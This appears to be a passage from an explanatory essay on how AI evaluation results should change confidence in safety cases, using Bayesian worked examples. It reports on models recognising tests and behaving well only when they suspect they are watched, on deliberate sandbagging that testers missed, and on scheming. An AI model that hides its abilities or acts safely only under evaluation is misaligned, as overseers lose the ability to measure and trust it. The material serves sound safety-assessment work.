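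Each result is the probability that a randomly chosen test record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

These figures depend on the method used. Using the same questions for every model could lower a result by up to 0.08. The scores for ordinary records also depended on which model had produced them, and every judge rated sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Some of the apparent skill at spotting tests may therefore come from recognising a writing style.

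We can roughly compare the benchmark results with the 96% needed for the reversal if we assume that the scores for tests and for ordinary use follow bell curves with equal spread. A model at 0.89 on the benchmark that mistook 10% of ordinary tasks for tests would recognise about 67% of tests, and a model at 0.76 would recognise about 39%. To recognise 96% of tests, the better model would have to mistake about half of its ordinary tasks for tests too. An unsafe model that behaved well whenever it was suspicious would therefore behave well in much of its real work. Newer models may be able to reach 96% with fewer such mistakes, and a test that looks especially artificial would be easier to spot than the average one in the benchmark.

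Li and colleagues also collect figures on how often models bring up being evaluated without being asked. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but they don't obviously behave as if they were unaware. So if such a model doesn't mention a test, that is very little evidence about whether it noticed.

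None of these studies supplies the 0.98 in the example. Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, and deliberately did not study whether they act on that recognition. They also didn't sort the models into safe and unsafe. Some studies they cite come closer, because researchers altered the internal signals associated with test awareness and found that the models' safety-related behaviour changed. Comparing pass rates with and without such changes could show how much awareness affects results on a particular test.

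Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave well because it knows someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Suppose half of all safe models treat the test as a game and pass only 80% of the time. The pass rate for safe models falls from 0.95 to 0.875, and a fail then lowers the probability of safety to 0.70 instead of 0.48. A developer can use this to argue that a fail is less alarming than it looks, but must also accept that a pass is slightly weaker evidence of safety, raising the probability only to 0.939.

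Sandbagging is harder to measure, because a deliberately low score looks like a low score from a model that tried its best. The auditing exercises and the Mythos Preview transcript described earlier show that models can sandbag and that testers can miss it, but they don't show how often a dangerous model would sandbag.

Low scores can also come from poor testing. Barnett and Thiergart describe a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one class of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. The first score understated the model's ability, and poor testing explains this without any need to suspect the model of holding back.

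Such doubts can substantially weaken the evidence from an evaluation. In the earlier cyberattack example, a low score raised the probability that the assistant lacked the ability from 0.70 to 0.917, assuming a capable assistant would score low only 20% of the time. If a capable assistant that would otherwise score high has a 30% chance of sandbagging, a capable assistant would score low 44% of the time, and the low score would raise the probability only to 0.834.

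### When the checker may be broken

An evaluation also needs something that decides whether each output is acceptable, such as a scoring program. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied what happens when this checker may be faulty. In one of their examples, an assessor starts with a confidence of 0.99583 that a piece of safety software fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the occasions when it is needed. After the software completes 17,921 tests with no reported failures, her confidence drops to 0.66803.

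This happens because the record is too good. She expects sound software to fail about 4 times in 10,000. That rate satisfies the claim, but it would usually produce about seven failures in this many tests. By her figures, sound software with a working checker has only about a 0.7% chance of a spotless record. A faulty checker never reports a failure, so it always produces a spotless record. The tests therefore raise the probability that the checker is faulty from 0.6% to 47%.

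She thinks that a faulty checker usually goes with a faulty specification, the document that sets out what the software should do, and that software built to a faulty specification would fail about a third of the time. Her probability that the specification is faulty rises from 0.4% to 33%, which accounts for nearly all of her lost confidence. She could still trust the software if the checker had nothing to do with its quality.

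In this example, a few failures would have raised her confidence, because any reported failure proves that the checker works. Learning only that there was at least one failure would have raised it to about 0.9999. But a company could record a "fail" for either seven failures, which would fit the claim, or 6,300, which would refute it.

Failure-free testing reduces confidence here because of three beliefs:

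- A faulty checker misses failures instead of inventing them.
- The checker's quality is linked to the software's.
- Acceptable software would probably have failed a few times, so a spotless record points more towards a faulty checker.

Littlewood and Wright chose the first as a pessimistic simplification, and they leave open whether real experts hold beliefs like these. In another of their examples, confidence also falls, from 0.99972 to 0.77064, after software passes formal verification, a mathematical check that it meets its specification.

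The effect disappears if the claim is that the software never fails. In the paper's model, perfect software is certain to produce a clean record, and a result that is certain if a claim is true can't count against that claim. Likewise, in the earlier example of evaluation awareness, a pass could lower confidence only because safe models failed 5% of the time.

A company can also test the checker. If the assessor gives it an output she knows is a failure and the checker reports the failure, then in this model the checker must be working. Her confidence after the same 17,921 clean tests would then be above 0.9999. Real checkers can catch some failures and miss others, so a company would need to test them with many kinds of failure.

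### Where could the pass rates come from?

Assessors can start from judgment, as the outside reviewers of the Gemini case did with their five-point scale. Bloomfield and Rushby offer a scale from "certain" to "very surprised", with a representative probability for each level. They think people generally find it easier to estimate how probable a result is if a claim is true than how probable the claim is given the result. Barrett and colleagues, who applied Assurance 2.0 to frontier AI, hoped the method would allow useful comparisons between pieces of evidence even if it couldn't produce a reliable absolute figure.

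Asking an assessor for more than one estimate exposes contradictions. Suppose she says that a pass would raise her confidence that a model is safe from 0.50 to 0.90, and that a safe model would pass with probability 0.90. These estimates imply that an unsafe model would pass with probability 0.10. If she also thinks that half of unsafe models would pass, she has to change at least one of her estimates.

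Experiments can replace some of this guesswork. A developer could deliberately train 20 assistants to sabotage code, run the test on all of them and count the passes. If 4 pass, the estimated pass rate is 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.44. If the pass rate for safe assistants is 0.95, the likelihood ratio for a pass is between about 2 and 17. The safe pass rate needs evidence too, but nobody can supply 20 capable assistants that are known to be safe. Older models too weak to sabotage anything may be the best substitute, though they may make more innocent mistakes.

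The main objection to this method is that models trained to misbehave may not resemble models that go wrong by themselves. Researchers usually train in a particular behaviour, so they know what they are looking for. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training might hide its deception in ways they haven't thought of, and might also have learned to recognise tests. Barnett and Thiergart raise a related problem for attempts to train sandbagging away, which is that developers can train a model to show its full ability only where they have examples of what success looks like.

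Training more saboteurs doesn't remove this uncertainty. Suppose a developer has tested thousands of them and knows that exactly 20% pass. If only 60% of naturally unsafe models resemble them, and the rest pass 98% of the time, the overall pass rate for unsafe models is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.98 = 0.512. This is the same as in the first evaluation-awareness example, so a pass again gives 0.944, compared with 0.977 if all unsafe models resembled the trained ones. The developer would learn more from a more varied set of saboteurs, including some taught to recognise tests.

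Trained models can also be harder to catch than natural ones, which would make a pass rate based on them too pessimistic. The model in Anthropic's missed audit may have been an example. Cases from real use offer a partial check on both kinds of error. When a released model misbehaves, its developer can look up the model's earlier scores on the relevant tests. But these cases are few, and they leave out any model whose misbehaviour nobody has noticed.

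## How should results change confidence in the whole safety case?

An evaluation result bears on one small part of a safety case, and its effect on the whole depends on the argument built on that part. For the coding assistant, the evidence is the record of the 200 staged tasks, which supports a claim about something measured, such as "the test found no sabotage". An argument step then leads from that claim to a more useful one, C, that the assistant attempts sabotage in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. Bloomfield and Rushby separate the two claims because the first only describes the evidence, so most of the doubt concerns the step to the second.

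The company then combines C with the other subclaims. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that it assigns a probability of 0.90 to the subclaim that reviewers catch nearly all sabotage and 0.95 to the side-claim that they see all the code. If the three are independent, the probability that all are true is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.684 before the test. It becomes 0.79 if the result is clean, 0.21 if the test finds sabotage and 0.57 if nobody reports a result. Weighted by the chance of each result, these figures average to the original 0.684, so the averaging rule holds for the whole case as well as for C. If every result seems to raise the overall probability, the company has made a mistake or changed another input.

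### Why long arguments score badly

Barrett and colleagues do this calculation with illustrative values for their hypothetical cyberattack case, in which a developer claims it can take its AI offline within seven days of a new kind of attack.

| Subclaim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in its side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
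| Staff revise the safety case within 5 days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The AI goes offline within 1 day of the safety claim becoming false | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

Another side-claim, that there is no delay between these stages, gets 0.8. Multiplying all seven inputs gives about 0.17. A more cautious method, the *sum of doubts*, subtracts each input from 1 and adds up the results. The doubts total 1.5, which is more than 1, so confidence is 0. Reaching 0.95 by either method would require each input to be about 0.993, and this example is only a fragment of a full safety case.

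Every extra subclaim lowers the product unless it is certain, so a thorough case can score lower than a sketchy one. With 100 independent subclaims at 0.99 each, the product is only 0.37. The product can also be lower than the probability of the claim itself. For example, if detection took two days and revision took three, the first subclaim would be false, but the developer could still meet the seven-day limit.

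Another drawback of summing doubts to track results is that the sum gives only a lower limit on confidence, which needn't obey the averaging rule. Once that limit reaches 0, a bad result can't lower it, but a good one may raise it.

Barrett and colleagues suggest getting some of the inputs from a panel of language models. They assigned expert roles to 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and had them revise their estimates over as many as five rounds. They report that, on 100 forecasting questions, the panel's probabilities matched how often events happened more closely than those from the forecasting site Metaculus. When they asked the panel about eight defeaters for a cyberattack case, it gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance of being upheld. The results varied little between runs, so the method is repeatable, but copies of one model probably make the same mistakes, so their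 agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 independent experts.

### Check the logic first

Bloomfield and Rushby originally proposed both methods of calculation but no longer recommend either for general use. In their current approach, assessors first check that the evidence is good enough and that each claim follows from the ones below it. Next they look for defeaters and resolve them. They calculate confidence only after that, using a formula that suits how the subclaims are related.

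If each subclaim depends on the one before, as in the cyberattack case, assessors multiply the probabilities, each assuming that the earlier stages succeeded. The result for that case is about 0.218 before including the last side-claim. If two different methods support the same claim, assessors multiply the doubts instead. For example, suppose testing gives 95% confidence that software contains no unreachable code, and analysing the code without running it gives 90%. The doubts are 5% and 10%, so the combined doubt is 0.5% and confidence is 99.5%. If assessors are only 90% confident that the methods are different enough, confidence in the claim falls to about 89.5%.

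For subclaims about separate situations, Bloomfield and Rushby use a weighted average. In their example, confidence is 90% for one hazard, 95% for another and 80% for other situations. With weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, the average is 90.5%. This is reasonable for a claim about a single occasion when one of these situations arises. But the claim that the system is safe in all three can't be more than 80% probable, because it can't be more probable than its least probable part.

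Averaging was a problem in Graydon and Holloway's examples with many subclaims because one very weak subclaim barely affected the total. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would reject such a case at the first stage, before any averaging. This is a good answer when a subclaim is clearly false, but it helps less when confidence in the subclaim is 0.70, because Assurance 2.0 leaves practitioners to decide how much confidence is enough to treat a subclaim as true.

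### Tests with the same blind spot

Multiplying doubts assumes that the methods fail independently. If two methods each give 49% confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate 74% for the pair, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%, depending on how much the methods overlap.

Evaluations often share a weakness. In the earlier example of evaluation awareness, safe models pass with probability 0.95. Unaware unsafe models (60% of the unsafe ones) pass with probability 0.20, and aware unsafe models with probability 0.98. Suppose a model's passes are independent once its type is known. The table shows the effect of repeating the test.

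| Passes in a row | Likelihood ratio if passes were fully independent | Actual likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.86 | 1.86 | 0.944 |
| 2 | 3.44 | 2.21 | 0.952 |
| 3 | 6.39 | 2.25 | 0.953 |
| 4 | 11.9 | 2.20 | 0.952 |
| 10 | 484 | 1.83 | 0.943 |

The first pass rules out most of the unaware models, so the second rules out fewer. After three passes, almost all the remaining unsafe models are aware. These models pass slightly more often than safe ones, so a fourth pass lowers confidence a little. A fail on the fourth test would raise confidence to about 0.97, if the company treats all fails alike. After ten passes, the company is no more confident than it was after one, but if it wrongly assumed that the results were independent, its confidence would be above 0.999.

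If aware models passed exactly as often as safe ones, further passes would never count against safety, but the likelihood ratio could never exceed 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. The company would learn more from a different test. Suppose safe models pass a second test with probability 0.95 and unsafe ones with probability 0.50, whether or not they recognise the first test. On its own, this test is about as informative as the first, with a ratio of 1.9. But one pass on each gives a ratio of 3.53, compared with 2.21 for two passes on the first. Barrett and colleagues give a formula for how much a second piece of evidence adds:

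**P(C given E₁ and E₂) / P(C given E₁) = P(E₂ given C and E₁) / P(E₂ given E₁)**

The second piece, E₂, helps most if it would be surprising after the first piece alone, but not if the claim were also true.

Dependence has the opposite effect when a case needs several subclaims to be true. In the cyberattack case, the same budget and staff may support detection, revision and shutdown. If this makes the three subclaims tend to be true or false together, multiplying their separate probabilities underestimates the chance that all three are true. With probabilities of 0.48, 0.81 and 0.56, the product is 0.22, but the actual chance could be as high as 0.48.

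### What should a bad result do?

A bad result may lower confidence in a subclaim, as finding sabotage does for C. If a result instead casts doubt on the evidence or the reasoning, the company should record a defeater.

Under Assurance 2.0, an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it targets "unsupported", along with every claim above it, up to the top-level claim. Barrett and colleagues say the confidence figures for those claims are then meaningless. If the defeater is correct, the company has to change the system or the argument. It can also accept a remaining doubt if the risk is negligible, but many small doubts may add up. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking tool might be acceptable when a hundred would not be.

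This stops a company from hiding a serious problem in an average. But once the company has dealt with the defeater, the top-level claim is supported again, and the company has to decide how confident to be in it now.

### Does removing a doubt add confidence?

In *eliminative argumentation*, confidence grows as people identify reasons for doubt and remove them. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly treat confidence as the share of concerns, weighted by probability, that the evidence has eliminated.

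Measuring confidence by the share of known doubts removed can produce misleading increases. Suppose a company has removed 8 of 10 known doubts, for a score of 0.80. A reviewer raises an eleventh, and the score falls to 0.73. The company removes that one too, and the score rises to 0.82, higher than before. A company could keep improving its score indefinitely by raising doubts that are easy to answer.

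Barrett and colleagues leave open whether removing a new doubt should only restore the earlier level of confidence or raise it further. The averaging rule allows either, and confidence can also end up lower than before. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a company is 90% confident that its system is safe. Reviewers raise a new doubt about 50% of safe systems and 60% of unsafe ones. Careful investigators would dismiss 90% of the doubts about safe systems but only a third of those about unsafe systems. Lenient investigators would dismiss 90% in both cases.

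| Outcome of the review | Confidence with careful investigators | Confidence with lenient investigators |
|---|---|---|
| No new doubt | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Doubt raised, then dismissed | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Doubt raised and upheld | 0.53 | 0.88 |

Raising the doubt lowers confidence from 0.90 to 0.88. If careful investigators then dismiss it, confidence rises above 0.90, because they would probably have upheld the doubt if the system were unsafe. A dismissal by the lenient investigators leaves confidence at 0.88. A company that wants credit for answering objections therefore has to show that it sometimes accepts them.

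The starting confidence must also allow for known doubts. In one example from Barrett and colleagues, refuting a defeater about undetected attacks raises confidence in the monitoring subclaim from 0.6 to 0.85, and in the seven-day claim from 0.17 to 0.25. Elsewhere they give this defeater a 0.75 chance of being upheld. If the 0.6 already allowed for that chance, the averaging rule would put confidence in the subclaim at about 0.52 after the defeater was upheld. That seems far too high, since the subclaim is that monitoring detects all new attacks within a day, and the defeater is based on attacks that went unnoticed for weeks. If confidence would instead fall to 0.10, for example, the starting figure should be about 0.29.

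Barrett and colleagues deliberately leave defeaters out of their 0.6, so the calculation isn't an error. But if a developer used such a baseline to track progress, refuting a known defeater would look like progress even though the original figure had never accounted for it.

### When the argument or the model changes

Sometimes a result calls for a new argument. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, consider a fictional company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. The danger is that the agent might be scheming. The paper draws on Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini and an external review of that case. The review found that the tests only weakly supported the claims about deployment.

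While developing the argument that RobotCorp could oversee the agent's code, they withdrew a *warrant*, or justification for a reasoning step, that the case had inherited. They also changed the defeaters about oversight and considered challenges to the claim that the company could take the agent offline in time. One challenge was that the code already in shipped products would remain there after the company switched off the agent. More generally, they say a defeater may lead a company to describe the system more broadly, allow it only in less critical settings, or reconsider the decision.

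They also warn against *pathological coherence*, where a case holds together only because it leaves out awkward facts. After any restructuring, reviewers should ask whether the case absorbs anomalies too easily, or makes sense only because someone has narrowed the system boundary. If RobotCorp limits the agent to less critical code, it may be more confident in the new claim, but it should also report how far its confidence in the old one fell. The trial shows that a case can change in response to problems, but because the company was fictional, it doesn't show that real decisions would improve.

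The model may change while the argument for its safety stays the same. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many companies rely on models that an outside supplier can update without notice. They propose tools that produce a new version of the safety case after each round of design or testing, and a registry where overseers can trace the changes.

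A software update can reduce confidence before anyone runs a new test. Suppose the coding assistant passed its test, bringing C to 0.92, and the supplier then updates it. The company thinks there is a 70% chance that the update doesn't affect sabotage. If it does, the old result is no evidence about the new version, and C would return to 0.80. C should now be 0.7 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 0.80 ≈ 0.88.

In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose estimating risk continually after release, using unexpected behaviour to update beliefs about a system's data, hardware and model. They don't claim that a company using this approach could always identify the source of a problem from behaviour alone, so it might know that something was wrong without knowing which subclaim to revise.

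### Writing down the results beforehand

A company can follow this procedure for each evaluation:

1. State the exact claim, the model version and the setting.
2. List every possible result, including "no result reported", so that exactly one will occur.
3. Write down how likely each result is and how confident the company would be after it, both in the subclaim and in the whole case.
4. Check that the weighted average of the later figures equals present confidence.
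5. Decide what to do after each result.
6. Record the result, any change to the figures or the argument, and the reason for it.

For the coding assistant, suppose the company requires confidence of at least 0.75 in the whole case before release. Its plan could look like this:

| Result | Probability | Confidence in C | Confidence in the whole case | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sabotage found | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.79 | Release |
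| Sabotage found | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.21 | Withhold and investigate |
| No result reported | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.57 | Withhold and find out why |

If the company instead wrote 0.85 for C after finding sabotage, reasoning that "our tests work", the average would be about 0.90, above the company's present confidence of 0.80. The check wouldn't show which number was wrong, but the company would have to change at least one before running the test.

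Bloomfield and Rushby's software testing example passes this check. Their inputs imply that the software has a 98.5% chance of being correct and a 97.6% chance of passing. A pass raises confidence to 99.49% and a fail lowers it to 59.21%. Weighted by the chance of each result, the average is still 98.5%. They consider the test poor because faulty software would pass about a third of the time. When they require a specification that is easier to test against, the result changes confidence more in either direction, to 99.85% after a pass or 36.33% after a fail.

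One AI safety researcher has published a forecast that covers part of such a plan, for scheming by future AI systems that outperform top human experts. The researcher gives about a 15% chance that the evidence will be favourable enough to lower the probability of scheming to around 3%. Lowering it to 0.25%, the researcher's example of an acceptable level of existential risk, would then take further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 13. On this forecast, even unusually good evidence of the expected kind wouldn't be enough.

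The forecast doesn't give figures for the other outcomes, but the averaging rule limits what they can be. If the researcher currently put the probability of scheming at 25% (a made-up figure), that probability would have to average about 29% across the remaining 85% of cases. The researcher also worries that people are building tests that could support a safety case if the results were good but wouldn't change anyone's actions if they were bad. This would be easier to spot if companies filled in the "Action" column beforehand.

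### Are the numbers worth having?

Most of these figures are guesses, and precise guesses can mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather. Verbal estimates can also mislead, as when officials interpreted "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion.

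Bloomfield and Rushby admit that the numbers in their testing example were "plucked from the air". They think the relationships between the numbers matter more than the exact values, and that estimating them makes people consider how the subclaims depend on one another. A company can vary a guess to see whether its decision would change. In the coding example, the company assumed that an assistant for which C is false would pass with probability 0.30. If that figure were above about 0.50, a clean result would no longer raise confidence in the whole case to 0.75. The company therefore needs good evidence that such an assistant would fail at least half the time, but it doesn't need an exact pass rate.

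Five evaluations with three possible results each have 243 combinations, which is too many to plan for individually. A company could write a table for each evaluation, model the weaknesses the evaluations share, and work out only the combinations that might change its decision. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly recommend simple formulas for most argument steps and detailed probability models only where the dependencies are complicated.

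This kind of calculation is least reliable for the most critical systems. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend it mainly for less critical ones and advise caution about the absolute values. A frontier developer therefore shouldn't treat 0.79 as proof that its model is safe enough to release. It can still use the table to compare arguments and to commit, before the test, to what a bad result would mean.
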